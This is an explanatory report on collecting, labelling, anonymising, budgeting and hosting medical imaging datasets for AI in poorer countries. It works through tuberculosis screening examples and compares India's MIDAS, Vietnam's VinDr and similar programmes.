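Unequal access to X-rays can distort a model's measured sensitivity. Suppose a district has 1,000 people with tuberculosis, 400 in the town and 600 in villages. Half of those in the town get an X-ray at the hospital, but only a tenth of those in the villages do, so the hospital's archive holds 200 patients from the town and 60 from the villages. If a model detects 90% of cases in the town and 70% in the villages, its sensitivity is 85% on the archive but 78% across the district.

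A statistician could correct for this by giving each villager in the archive five times the weight of each townsperson, which brings the estimate back to 78%. But the correction works only if the 60 villagers who reached the hospital resemble the 540 who didn't, and they probably don't. They may be richer than their neighbours, or so ill that their families borrowed money for the journey. Advanced disease is also easier to see on an X-ray.

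The alternative is community sampling, in which the team chooses villages or households at random, takes a machine to them and invites everyone. This is realistic for chest X-rays but would be much harder with MRI. allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* (2026) describes a study that screened nearly 10,000 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, with AI reading the X-rays. A larger South African programme had covered more than 450,000 people with 33 mobile clinics by December 2024. Screening programmes exist to find patients, so their X-rays don't automatically become a research dataset, but these examples suggest that teams can get the equipment to communities and that many people will attend.

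Community samples also miss people, such as workers who are away when the van comes. But the team can count the people who were invited and did not attend, and compare their ages and villages with those of the people who did. A hospital archive does not allow this comparison because it has no list of the people who never came to the hospital.

It is safer to collect X-rays from both sick and healthy people in each place, and to report the results for each place separately, than to combine sick patients from the archive with healthy people from the villages. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) warns that merging data from different sources can create shortcuts. Here, a model could score well just by telling the hospital's X-ray machine from the van's.

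### How many people to include

The number depends on how precise an answer the hospital wants. Suppose it expects the model to have a sensitivity of about 90% and wants to estimate this to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives the number of people with the disease that the test set must contain:

n = z² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

To estimate sensitivity, a study needs n people with the disease, where n = z² × Se × (1 − Se) / d². Se is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If Se is 0.9 and d is 0.05, n is 138.3, so the hospital needs 139 people with tuberculosis. If 2% of villagers have the disease, the team must screen about 7,000 people (139 / 0.02).

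The archive's main attraction is that it requires fewer patients. If 20% of the patients whom doctors send for an X-ray have tuberculosis, about 700 patients will supply the same 139 cases. The estimate would be just as precise, but it would apply to patients who are probably sicker than those in the villages. Adding more archive patients would narrow the margin of error without making the sample more representative of the villages.

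A survey of 7,000 people has about an even chance of finding fewer than 139 cases, so a careful team would plan for roughly 8,000, which makes a shortfall unlikely. It would need even more people if it sampled whole villages, because neighbours tend to resemble and infect one another, so each extra person from the same village adds less information.

The hospital needs 139 cases from each group it wants to report on separately. To report results for men and women with the same precision, the team would have to screen about 14,000 people, assuming the disease is equally common in both. Splitting the original 7,000 by sex would give each estimate a margin of error of about seven points. For a group with a prevalence of 0.5%, the team would have to screen 27,800 people. Many local datasets will therefore be large enough to test a model's average performance but too small to show whether it performs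 poorly for the poorest patients or young children.

All of these figures are for testing a model. There is no such formula for the amount of data needed for training, which ranges from data from a handful of women for adapting a fetal ultrasound model to tens of thousands of X-rays for improving rib fracture detection.

### Too few scanners, and too few people to run them

The district hospital may well have an X-ray machine, but for other scans, the number of machines limits how much data a whole country can produce. *Closing the Cancer Imaging Gap with Pragmatic Innovation*, a 2025 summary of a journal article, provides the figures below for CT scanners and radiologists. *Global disparities in access to diagnostics and therapies* (Ruge, Verheyen and colleagues, 2026) provides those for MRI and PET-CT.

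| Per million people | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| CT scanners | 38.8 | 0.7 |
| MRI scanners | 27.1 | 0.18 |
| PET-CT scanners | 3.43 | 0.01 |
| Radiologists | 93 | 1 |

At these rates, a low-income country of 20 million people would have 14 CT scanners and 20 radiologists. If each scanner examined 15 patients a day for 250 days a year, the country would produce about 52,500 scans a year. All its hospitals together would need almost seven years to produce as many scans as Zhu and colleagues obtained from one New York hospital system, and that dataset included only head scans.

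Scanner availability varies among LMICs in ways that the low-income average does not show. Africa has 2.61 CT scanners per million people and Asia 9.97, compared with 22.07 in Europe, and several African countries have no CT or MRI scanners, according to *Pediatric Stroke in Asia and Africa*. The paper also cites an assessment that found most MRI machines in Africa were obsolete or low-field models, which produce weaker signals. *Case-based review of low-field MRI in resource-constrained settings* reports a total of about 126 MRI machines in all low-income countries in 2025, compared with 32,814 in high-income countries.

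Most of these scanner counts come from one source, the IAEA's *Medical imAGIng and Nuclear mEdicine global resources database (IMAGINE)*, which covers more than 170 countries and territories. The agency compiles it from research and voluntary contributions, and warns that its accuracy depends on them. The gap between rich and poor countries is far too large to result from errors in the data, but small differences between poor countries may not be meaningful.

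Staff shortages are also severe. The European Union averages 127 radiologists per million people, compared with 1.7 in Ghana and less than one in several other African countries, according to *Characteristics and Distribution of Radiologists in Saudi Arabia*. Buying machines doesn't solve this, because many rural clinics have machines but no trained staff to operate them, according to *‘Challenges and opportunities for imaging on a global scale’ special collection* (de la Peña, Jackson and colleagues, 2025).

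Images from low-resource hospitals are often harder to use. In RSNA's *AI Network in Africa Seeks to Solve Resource Disparities*, imaging scientist Udunna Anazodo attributes this to infrequent maintenance, unreliable power, high staff turnover and irregular supplies of contrast material, the dye that makes vessels and tumours stand out. Many hospitals also have no fixed scanning protocols, so two radiographers may image the same condition differently.

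Staff should remove a poor image only if a doctor would refuse to read it and would take it again. Sambasivan and colleagues describe models for detecting eye disease that were trained on clean images and failed when specks of dust appeared. An interviewee in India feared that a model could mistake the blur from a drop of oil or water for cancer. If a clinic's machine will produce blurred images when doctors use the model, the test set should include such images, marked as blurred.

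### Storing the images and getting them out

A digital X-ray is normally saved in DICOM, a standard format that machines from different manufacturers can share. Hospitals keep these files in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), with one copy on a local server and a backup elsewhere, as *Knowledge, Utilisation, and Challenges of Medical Doctors* explains. If a hospital has no archive, the machine's own disk eventually fills up and staff delete old images. Hospitals that still use film must first digitise each sheet.

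*Bridging the AI Gap in Clinical Imaging* (Soreta, Andom and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual obstacles in LMICs as the cost of buying and maintaining equipment, software fees, power cuts and poor networks. *Clinicians' perspective of picture archiving and communication systems* reports that even in South Africa, a middle-income country, most public hospitals have only a small archive that serves the radiology department, and that they adopted the technology later than private hospitals because they lacked money. The longest digital records in such a country therefore probably belong to patients who could afford private care, which adds to the selection bias.

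Soreta and colleagues believe that cloud services and free software have made a reliable archive affordable. But a cloud archive needs an internet connection, and only 54% of people in LMICs use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. *Health professionals' technology readiness on the acceptance of teleradiology* reports frequent power cuts, low bandwidth and too few technical experts at public hospitals in northwest Ethiopia. Money seems to have been a bigger limit there than technology. The telecommunications company had a team to provide access and support within six hours, but a hospital director said there was no budget for more bandwidth.

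The time needed to upload a dataset depends on the type of scan. If a chest X-ray takes up 15 megabytes, 7,000 of them come to 105 gigabytes. Uploading them at two megabits per second would take almost five days if the connection never failed. The same number of CT scans, at 250 megabytes each, would take nearly 12 weeks. For CT, posting an encrypted hard disk may be better.

Retrieval can also fail because the archive was built for doctors to look up one patient by name, while the data manager needs every adult chest X-ray from a given period. Staff may have entered the type of examination in several different ways or left it out. Searching only for records with complete, standard entries would over-represent images from the busiest machine or the most careful radiographer.

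### Removing names and keeping the link to the patient

A DICOM file carries the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number alongside the image, and some machines also print the name on the image. The data manager replaces these with a study code. Someone in the hospital must keep a secure list that connects codes to patients, because test results that arrive later will need to be added to the dataset.

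Small clinics can manage this step. In Lesotho, five remote clinics remove patients' identities from chest X-rays and upload them to a server, where software scores each one for tuberculosis. A radiologist in the capital reviews the image and the score, and the clinic receives a report. Soreta and colleagues, who work with the organisation that runs the scheme, report that the tuberculosis detection rate rose from 22% to 63% within a year. These are unpublished programme data without a comparison group, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. But because the reports are useful for their patients, the clinics have a better reason to keep sending images than a request from a researcher.

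Teams can also remove too much information when anonymising images. Without age, sex and the make of scanner, nobody can check whether a model works for children or on a particular machine. Yet a village, an exact age and a rare disease may together identify one person. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between detailed records and privacy. A reasonable compromise is to replace exact ages with age bands and villages with districts, and to keep the finer details inside the hospital.

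Linking images to outcomes is probably the hardest step where patients move between hospitals. Ruge and colleagues cite a study of 331 high-risk patients in western Kenya, more than half of whom had visited between seven and ten hospitals before doctors confirmed lung cancer. The patients had experienced symptoms for eight months on average. The first hospital may hold an early X-ray, which would be the most valuable kind for training a model to find cancer sooner, while another holds the diagnosis. If the first hospital treats a missing diagnosis as a healthy result, it will label an early cancer as normal.

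Researchers in Sweden could match ECGs to national death certificates. Where there is no national death register, clerks have to search laboratory books or telephone patients, and they will find some patients more easily than others. The data manager should therefore record "unknown" as a separate outcome, and compare patients with known and unknown outcomes before excluding anyone.

### One reader, three readers or a laboratory test

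The cheapest way to label an image is to have one radiologist read it. A panel of radiologists costs more but usually makes fewer mistakes, while a laboratory test detects the disease directly. A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters when the disease is rare.

Of the 7,000 villagers, 140 have tuberculosis. Each radiologist detects it on the X-rays of 80% of the people who have it and clears 90% of those who don't. In the panel, three radiologists read every X-ray separately and the majority decides. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent.

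| Source of the label | Sick people labelled sick | Sick people labelled healthy | Healthy people labelled sick | Positive labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 112 | 28 | 686 | 14% |
| Majority of three | 125 | 15 | 192 | About 40% |
| Perfect laboratory test | 140 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If the hospital tested a flawless model against the single radiologist's labels, the model's sensitivity would appear to be 14%, because most of the positive labels would be wrong. Against the panel's labels, it would appear to be about 40%. Among patients with a 20% prevalence, about 89% of the panel's positive labels would be correct, so panels are much more useful for hospital patients than for village screening.

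Real panels do worse than this because radiologists tend to make the same mistakes. If tuberculosis leaves no visible mark on the X-ray, a panel of ten will miss it, just like a single reader.

Laboratory tests also have limits. Some people, especially young children, cannot cough up a sputum sample. For cancer, the equivalent test is a biopsy, which a pathologist must examine. Ruge and colleagues cite an informal 2012 survey in which most African countries averaged fewer than one pathologist per million people. In many parts of sub-Saharan Africa, doctors still diagnose lung cancer from sputum or fluid, which may confirm a cancer without revealing its type. A laboratory result also doesn't show where the disease is on an image, so a radiologist may still have to mark it.

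Giving sputum tests only to the people whom the model flags would save money but inflate the estimate of its sensitivity. If the model flags 126 of the 140 cases, the 14 it misses are never tested, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 90%.

A better plan is to test everyone the model flags and a random fifth of the rest. With a specificity of 80%, the model flags about 1,500 people, so this plan takes about 2,600 tests instead of 7,000. The sample should include about three of the 14 missed cases, and each would count as five. But with such small numbers, chance affects the estimate a lot. Finding two missed cases would put the sensitivity at 93%, and finding four would put it at 86%.

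The hospital can also use its experts more sparingly. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues point out that training labels can be rougher than test labels, so novices can label the training set while specialists concentrate on the test set. Studies have found that people without medical training can mark surgical instruments in images from keyhole surgery, though this is much easier than recognising early tuberculosis. A hospital without a radiologist often cannot extract labels from reports, because many of its X-rays never get a report.

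### Settling disagreements

Some disagreement between labelers comes from unclear instructions. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that "opacity", a standard word for a pale area on a chest X-ray, has different meanings in different countries and no direct translation in some languages. They advise having several people label a small set first to see how much their labels differ. Readers tend to agree on the outline of a large organ such as the liver but disagree about small structures such as lung nodules. If two radiologists disagree about a fifth of the trial images, the team should rewrite the instructions before paying to have thousands more labeled.

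When real disagreements remain, a third radiologist needs to see only those images. In the example, two readers would disagree on about 1,280 of the 7,000 X-rays. Sending these to a third reader gives the same majority labels as having all three read every image, but takes 15,280 readings instead of 21,000. At one minute each, that is still more than six weeks of full-time work. A country with one radiologist per million people has, on average, one radiologist for every two districts of half a million people.

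Discussion can resolve cases that a vote cannot, though junior doctors may defer to a senior colleague. The team should keep each reader's original answer along with the final label. Later users can then test a model separately on images that all the readers found easy and images on which they disagreed.

### Documenting, hosting and updating

Whoever documents the dataset should record how patients entered it, which machines took the images, who labelled them and what is missing. Even details that seem trivial can matter. Sambasivan and colleagues describe an American team that collected data in a Nordic ocean and noted the time of a lunch break. That note later explained an odd stretch of data and saved a large part of the dataset. A medical robotics team lost four months of data because details were missing and collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context.

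Staff turnover makes written records more important in a low-resource hospital, since the only person who knows when a machine was out of adjustment may leave. Well-known datasets from rich institutions also have gaps in their documentation. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that Stanford published CheXpert without the recommended description of the data. Some of CheXpert's creators later helped write one, but the dataset's page does not link to it.

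Hosting means keeping the files somewhere safe and giving approved users access. The hospital's own server may fail during a power cut, and a foreign host raises questions about ownership and consent. Each release needs a version number and a permanent identifier so researchers can tell whether they used the same data.

Updating is easy to leave out of a budget because it begins after the project seems to be over. A dataset needs updating when users find wrong labels, or when the hospital buys a new machine or starts to see different patients. Soreta and colleagues warn that new equipment and protocols reduce a model's accuracy over time, and recommend continuing to check the model after a hospital starts using it. For these checks, the district hospital would need a modest supply of recent, well-labelled X-rays every year. A dataset collected only in 2026 would gradually become less representative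 of the hospital's current patients and machines.

### A rough budget

Published prices for this work are hard to find. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that companies do much of the most careful labelling and keep it private, which makes it difficult to compare cost with quality. The numbers of people and readings in the table come from the calculations above, but all the prices are guesses. The table also assumes that staff must search 1,400 archive records to find 700 with a usable X-ray and a laboratory result.

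| | Hospital archive, 700 patients | Community survey, 7,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Taking X-rays, at $15 each | $0 | $105,000 |
| Sputum tests, at $15 each | $0 | $105,000 |
| Finding and matching records, at $10 each | $14,000 | $0 |
| Radiologists' readings, at $2 each | $3,000 | $31,000 |
| Data manager and storage for a year | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $42,000 | $266,000 |

The survey and the archive each include about 140 people with tuberculosis, but the survey costs more than six times as much, mostly because it requires new X-rays and sputum tests. Even if these cost half as much as assumed, the survey would still cost almost four times as much as the archive. Testing only a sample of the people the model classifies as negative would save about $66,000 but make the results less certain.

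The survey costs $38 per person, three times what the hospitals in the earlier hypothetical city paid to release an existing X-ray. It would be wasteful for a hospital that only wants to triage coughing patients. If the hospital plans to screen villages, however, the cheaper archive would yield precise results for hospital patients rather than for the villagers it will screen.

The largest item the budget doesn't list separately is the X-ray machine, along with its power supply and repairs. The budget includes these in the $15, which is plausible only if an existing screening programme can share its van.

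### Data cascades

Mistakes in the early steps often go unnoticed until someone uses the model. Sambasivan and colleagues call this a data cascade, a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes damage later. Of their 53 interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The table gives the share of interviewees who reported each of the four main causes.

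| Cause | All | India | East and West Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, surroundings or behaviour that changed | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the subject, such as medicine | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards for developers and data collectors | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

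Cascades of the first kind took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and almost always appeared after developers had deployed the model. Some teams then abandoned the project.

The regional differences fit the idea that collecting data through overstretched local partners creates extra problems, but the groups are small. Conflicting rewards affected eight of the 14 people working in Africa and two of the 16 in the United States. Only 19 of the 53 participants worked in health. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone at work, so the figures rest on what people remembered and chose to report. The findings are good evidence that such failures are common and show how they happen, but a hospital can't use them to estimate its own chance of failure.

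The interviewees said their field rewards new models and treats data as routine labour. Publications about models lead to jobs, and clients are reluctant to pay for careful data collection. The work falls to nurses and other field staff who already work full time and are often paid little or nothing extra for it. A start-up founder in India recalled a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month (about $40 at the time) regardless of the data's quality, and who eventually lost the motivation to collect it. In a few projects, field workers invented data.

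At that wage, doubling the pay of 20 field workers for three months would cost about $2,400, less than 1% of the hypothetical survey's budget. Repeating a tenth of the survey because its records were unusable would cost about ten times as much.

Money alone isn't enough to get usable data. In another Indian health project, 25% to 30% of recordings were too short to analyse because doctors didn't want to spend so long on a test whose purpose they didn't understand. The team had to explain why the length mattered. A different team gave its field partners immediate feedback on data quality, and the partners became more careful.

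High payments can also distort a sample. In a few projects, they led workers to collect too many examples of some kinds. If the district hospital paid radiographers for each X-ray, they would have good reason to stay in the nearest large village, and the dataset would again leave out people in more remote places.

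## Who runs and pays for datasets in poorer countries

The hypothetical district hospital could hardly fund a $266,000 survey from its own budget, and other hospitals would share the benefit, so someone else usually has to pay. A government research agency paid in India, and a private conglomerate paid in Vietnam. Elsewhere, research groups have led the work, including some based in rich countries.

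### MIDAS, a public programme in India

In September 2022, the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), a government agency, and the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) agreed to build medical datasets that represent India's diversity. The programme is called Medical Imaging Datasets for India (MIDAS). IISc (2022) named ARTPARK, a non-profit foundation it promotes, as the technology and management partner. ICMR funds the programme, according to Kernel's *The MIDAS touch* (2024), an article in IISc's magazine.

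In MIDAS, each hub is an institution that takes charge of one disease and gathers images with several partners, called spokes. They upload the images to a central database that IISc and ARTPARK build, and experts check whether the data meet the inclusion criteria. Raghu Dharmaraju, who runs ARTPARK, told Kernel that the criteria would set the numbers of men and women, of patients with and without the disease, and of early and late cases. Such quotas can correct some imbalances in a hospital's archive, but people who never reach a hospital will still be missing.

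MIDAS started with oral cancer, and researchers at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in Delhi began by labelling images from routine care that were seven years old. Sri Ramachandra's *Generate Medical Imaging Datasets (MIDAS) for Tobacco-Induced Oral Lesions* describes how another partner digitises glass slides of oral lesions and converts them to the DICOM format. The slides can supply labels based on a pathologist's diagnosis. MIDAS now works with 13 hospitals on four groups of diseases and has opened a hub for tuberculosis, according to its *Building India's Health AI Infrastructure*.

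### Grading the datasets

MIDAS grades each dataset before releasing it. Rana and colleagues describe a Dataset Quality Matrix that covers representativeness, documentation, technical fidelity and governance. Each dataset receives a score from 0 to 100, which sets its grade as Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum or Diamond, and then undergoes an external audit.

The score was probably less exact than it sounds. In a draft of the next version, ICMR (2025) describes quality assessment in the first version as "largely qualitative and expert-led". This description is compatible with a numerical score if experts chose the numbers by judgement, but then a 75 from one panel may not mean the same as a 75 from another.

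The new version, MIDAS 2.0, tries to fix this with written criteria for 15 domains. ICMR has reused the acronym, which now stands for Metric-based Integrity and Data Assessment System, and experts are reviewing the draft. A reviewer gives each domain 0 to 4 points, and the overall score is

CQI = (sum of domain scores / maximum possible score) × 100

ICMR's *MIDAS 2.0* sets the Composite Quality Index (CQI) threshold at 70 for Gold and 95 for Diamond. ICMR would hold back a dataset scoring below 50 for improvement.

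A weakness of the formula is that it gives every domain the same weight, so population representativeness counts as much as reporting the energy that computers use. Ordinary scans are scored on 14 domains, because the one on synthetic data doesn't apply, and the maximum is 56 points. A dataset gets no points for representativeness if nobody knows how its patients were chosen and it has no demographic fields. If it gets 3 points in twelve other domains and 4 in the last, it still has 40 points, a score of 71 and a Gold grade. A minimum score for representativeness would solve the problem, and ICMR could add one during the review.

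It is also unclear how independent the grades will be. Under ICMR's *Dataset Quality and Trust Framework (Technical Version)* (2025), a hospital first assesses its own dataset. A "nodal centre" then checks the evidence and calculates the score, and a committee set up by the same centre endorses it. IISc was the nodal centre for the original programme and also helped to build the database. If IISc keeps that role, the reviewer will be independent of the hospital but not of MIDAS.

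ICMR uses a separate privacy score to help decide who may use the data. For records in a table, it divides 100 by the number of people in the smallest group sharing the same identifying details, such as age, sex and region. It multiplies the result by 1.5 for stigmatised conditions, including tuberculosis. A tuberculosis dataset whose smallest group has five people would score 100/5 × 1.5, or 30, and would be open only to approved users even if it were rated Gold. ICMR warns against simply applying this kind of calculation to full-resolution images and says assessors should simulate attempts to identify patients from them.

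### What MIDAS has released

Rana and colleagues report that MIDAS released its first Gold-graded dataset in October 2024. It has 1,000 images of oral lesions from six Indian cancer centres, and its licence forbids commercial use. A second Gold dataset, built with neurosurgeons at AIIMS, followed in March 2025. It covers dural lesions, which are growths and inflammation in the membrane around the brain. Both datasets include patients' age, gender and ethnicity, which most of the FDA's summaries leave out.

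A thousand images is few compared with the 5,000 oral images that AIIMS had labelled by February 2024, when it was aiming for 50,000. The Biocon Foundation's outreach programmes in India produced 31,601 images between 2011 and 2023, of which 29,574 were usable, according to *Robust Lightweight Deep Learning Models for Oral Cancer Screening* (2026). About one in six of those showed a suspicious lesion, so they are closer to what a health worker would see when screening a village than images from cancer centres are.

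The MIDAS images are more useful for testing a model than for training one. If half of the 1,000 images show disease and each comes from a different patient, the 500 positive cases would be enough to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within three percentage points. But each centre would have only about 83 positive cases, giving a margin of more than six points, so a developer could not reliably tell whether a model works worse at one centre than at another. Harpreet Singh of ICMR told Kernel that India lacked a strong way to evaluate the cancer and tuberculosis tools that foreign companies were already deploying there, and that those companies could test them on MIDAS data. A well-labelled set of 1,000 images would be valuable for such testing, provided that the non-commercial licence allows it.

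The programme has grown since then, but unevenly. MIDAS's *Disease Datasets* listed these records in March 2026:

| Disease group | Datasets | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Oral | 6 | 3,100 |
| Breast | 1 | 583 |
| Eye | 1 | 60 |
| Brain | 1 | 57 |

The brain dataset is presumably the one listed on AIKosh, India's national AI repository, as the *Dural-Based Lesion Research Dataset*. But that entry describes 500 cases from hubs and another 100 from each spoke. Most likely, the entry describes the plan and MIDAS has released about a tenth of it.

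### What 738 downloads mean

As evidence of demand, Rana and colleagues report that AIKosh users downloaded the oral dataset 738 times within a month, ranking it third of 5,577 datasets on a trending list. That is a good start for a specialised medical dataset, but the figure is hard to interpret. In June 2026, the AIKosh entry for the *Oral Cancer Imaging and Clinical Dataset* showed 11,693 views, 2,056 redirects and only seven downloads, so the 738 may have been mostly clicks on a link to another site. The entry also carried the dural dataset's description by mistake and gave no licence. Users would have learned little from it about what the images showed or how to use them legally, even though documentation is one of the four things that MIDAS grades.

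Even real downloads show only that people were interested in the data, not that they used it. The clearest sign of use comes from inside the programme, where health workers had tried an oral screening app linked to MIDAS on almost 2,400 patients at AIIMS and its centres, according to ThePrint. Deepika Mishra, who oversees the collection of oral images at AIIMS, said the app was still in development. Outside researchers can also choose other data. *Data-Augmented Multimodal Feature Fusion for Multiclass Visual Recognition of Oral Cancer Lesions* (2025), for instance, used an open collection with 2,271 photographs of lesions and 729 of healthy mouths.

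The main account of MIDAS also comes from people who run it. Singh and Debnath Pal of IISc are among its five authors, and the programme's website lists both as leading investigators. They declared no conflicts of interest, and they may well have no financial ones. But they had a reason to present the programme as a success, so an outside evaluation would be much more convincing.

MIDAS now has a second supporter. In May 2026, ICMR signed an agreement with IndiaAI, the government's AI programme (News On AIR's *India AI and ICMR sign MoU to accelerate responsible AI Adoption* (2026)). TelecomTalk reports that IndiaAI offers computing power and its dataset platform, AIKosh, to which ICMR will add MIDAS datasets and tools. This makes MIDAS less dependent on one agency, but it still relies on a single government.

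### VinDr, a company's datasets in Vietnam

The company VinBigData built the best-known datasets in Vietnam. It is one of the subsidiaries through which the conglomerate Vingroup invests in research, according to The Investor's *Vingroup expands into surgical robotics with new medical technology venture*. VinBigData collected more than 100,000 chest X-rays that two large hospitals had taken between 2018 and 2020.

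Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) explain in *VinDr-CXR* how the team prepared the images. Software deleted names and dates from the files and erased any text on the images. A small neural network discarded children's scans, poor-quality images and scans of other body parts, and ten people then checked the images by eye. The team randomly chose 18,000 of the remaining images for release.

Seventeen radiologists labelled the images. They drew boxes around 22 kinds of abnormality and recorded six overall judgements, such as tuberculosis or no finding. Three radiologists read each of the 15,000 training images separately. For the 3,000 test images, two colleagues with more experience reviewed the three readings and agreed on a final answer. That makes about 60,000 readings, which would cost $120,000 at the $2 per reading assumed for the district hospital, and probably more because drawing boxes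 takes time.

The labels depend on fewer radiologists than the total suggests. *Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (2022) found that the same three people had annotated 94% of the abnormal training scans, so a model trained on those scans learns mostly from three readers' habits. The radiologists saw no clinical information, so the labels on the 643 tuberculosis images are opinions based on the X-ray alone, with no sputum test to confirm them. Because the team chose images at random, the training set also has few examples of rare findings, including only one broken collarbone.

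VinBigData also needed labels for its own diagnostic software. *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022) describes this software, which the group developed and tested on 54,485 labelled studies, three times as many as it released. Commercial use is one way around the public-good problem, because a company that needs labels for a product will pay for them without a grant and can give some away at little cost. But it will choose the diseases that suit its product, and it can stop whenever its plans change. Vingroup dissolved another medical technology business, VinMedtech, in late 2025 and later launched a venture in surgical robots.

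The datasets have so far been safe from such changes because they are stored on PhysioNet, an American repository for medical research data. PhysioNet also hosts three later VinDr collections, which contain 5,000 breast examinations, 9,125 chest X-rays of children, and 10,469 spine X-rays. Two people read each breast examination, and a third settled disagreements. Anyone who wants the chest X-rays has to sign an agreement to use them only for research or teaching and not to pass them on.

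Other researchers have used VinDr a great deal. A public Kaggle contest used a version of the chest dataset, and the Microsoft and Mayo Clinic team used VinDr to test its encoders on Vietnamese patients.

Nobody seems to be updating the data, however. In mid-2026, PhysioNet still offered the first version of the adult chest X-rays (*VinDr-CXR*; Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2021), the mammograms (*VinDr-Mammo*; Pham, Nguyen Trung and Nguyen, 2022) and the children's X-rays (*VinDr-PCXR*; Pham, Tran and Nguyen, 2022). These datasets are still useful for comparing models, but they are becoming less representative of Hanoi's hospitals.

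VinDr also shows that a dataset can be popular without qualifying for a high grade. Under ICMR's draft rules, a dataset must include figures for how often readers agreed on each finding to earn 3 of the 4 points for labelling. Nguyen and colleagues published none, so VinDr, the most widely used collection described here, would not earn those 3 points.

### Retinal photographs from Brazil

PhysioNet also hosts two Brazilian collections of retinal photographs, BRSET and mBRSET. Researchers can keep such datasets useful without adding new patients. In March 2026, according to PhysioNet, David Restrepo, Chenwei Wu and colleagues released embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the images, for both collections. A student can use them to train a simple classifier in minutes on an ordinary laptop, without the graphics processors needed to train a network on the photographs themselves.

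PhysioNet gives a small team permanent storage, standard agreements and an audience that already knows the site, all of which the team would struggle to provide alone. But datasets from Vietnam and Brazil now rely on the same foreign host, so users of both would be affected if it lost its funding or changed its rules. AIKosh keeps data under Indian control, but the mixed-up entry for the oral dataset suggests that a national repository also needs staff to look after it.

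### Projects that depend on a few researchers

The Africa Neuroimaging Archive aims to build a public collection of annotated brain MRI scans from Africa. Its director, Udunna Anazodo, works at McGill University in Canada. In early 2023, RSNA reported that she and Abiodun Fatade, who runs a private radiology company in Lagos, had set up a laboratory inside the company to develop and test AI tools. The laboratory planned to spend the next two years working on the archive and training radiologists and scientists.

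Putting the laboratory in a working radiology practice lets its staff see the scans that African clinics actually produce and try a tool where doctors would use it. But the arrangement relied on one scientist and one company, and the plan covers only two years, so it is unclear who will pay for storage and corrections in the third year.

The project also benefited from joining an established contest. In the annual Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS), which had been running for a decade by 2021, researchers compete to outline tumours on MRI scans. BraTS-Africa, which Anazodo helped to organise, added scans from African patients to the challenge. People who set up a new archive normally have to find users for it, whereas a contest of the kind that Papyan and colleagues favour supplies them.

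Pranav Rajpurkar's laboratory at Harvard leads Medical AI Data for All (MAIDA), which gathers images from hospitals around the world and shares them publicly. Rajpurkar Lab's *MAIDA* lists three uses, all based on chest X-rays: checking the position of breathing tubes in adults, doing the same in newborns, and detecting pneumonia in emergency departments. Misplaced tubes are a serious problem, affecting 7% to 15.5% of adults who have a breathing tube. But a district hospital in Malawi might well have chosen different uses, since only hospitals with intensive care can use a tool that checks tubes, and the list does not include tuberculosis.

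The page also had an advertisement for a full-time "relationship manager". This job is worth funding because persuading hospitals to share images takes months of letters and meetings, but it is the kind of job that disappears when a laboratory's grant ends.

### The programmes compared

A dash marks a point that RSNA's article or the Harvard laboratory's page does not cover.

| | MIDAS | VinDr | Africa Neuroimaging Archive | MAIDA |
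|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started by | ICMR and IISc | VinBigData | A scientist in Canada and a radiologist in Lagos | A Harvard laboratory |
| Paid for by | ICMR | Vingroup | — | — |
| Size | About 3,800 records | 18,000 adult chest X-rays and three other collections | — | — |
| Labelled by | Researchers at partner hospitals | Radiologists | — | Teams from several disciplines |
| Access | Non-commercial (oral images) | Research and teaching, after signing an agreement | Public, as planned | Public |
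| Use by others | Downloads | A contest and published tests of models | A contest | — |
| After the first funding | ICMR still involved, IndiaAI added | Files still available, no new version | Two-year plan ended in 2025 | — |

VinDr has the best record of use, perhaps less because of money than because it offered many images of a common type, with labels that fit a standard task, on a site that researchers already visited. MIDAS could copy most of this cheaply by placing its oral images in a contest and correcting their entry on AIKosh. Matching the number of images would be harder, because oral lesions are much less common than chest X-rays.

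All four programmes depend heavily on one organisation or a few people. MIDAS looks the most secure, because ICMR, the government agency that pays for its datasets, can fund them for decades, and tuberculosis will remain a concern for it. But ICMR also writes the rules for grading the datasets and employs one of the programme's leaders. If its priorities changed, no other Indian institution is an obvious replacement.

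### Lessons from national platforms in richer countries

Rich countries have also struggled to keep such programmes going. *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development* (2024) reports that staff at England's health service, who were planning a national imaging platform, found 34 initiatives abroad and chose seven for closer study, in Canada, China, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, Sweden and the United States. They chose these for their similarity to the British plan and partly for their importance to British trade, so none was in a low-income country. They interviewed 13 people from six of the seven, who mostly described their own projects, so the findings are advice from insiders and do not measure what works.

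Their main advice on funding was to show early that a platform benefits patients, because governments keep paying for things that visibly help. For MIDAS, a trial showing that its screening app finds cancers sooner would probably do more to protect the budget than another thousand downloads.

It also helps to start from records that already exist. Sweden's platform grew out of national registries created under an earlier government mandate. The American platform began during the COVID-19 pandemic, but despite the urgency, it was still signing agreements with hospitals and had no images at the time of the study. Japan's platform had more than ten million images from at least 60 hospitals, but they were available only for research, and its users were mainly academics. India's approach is more like the American one, with separate hospitals joining over several years, which makes its slow growth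 less surprising.

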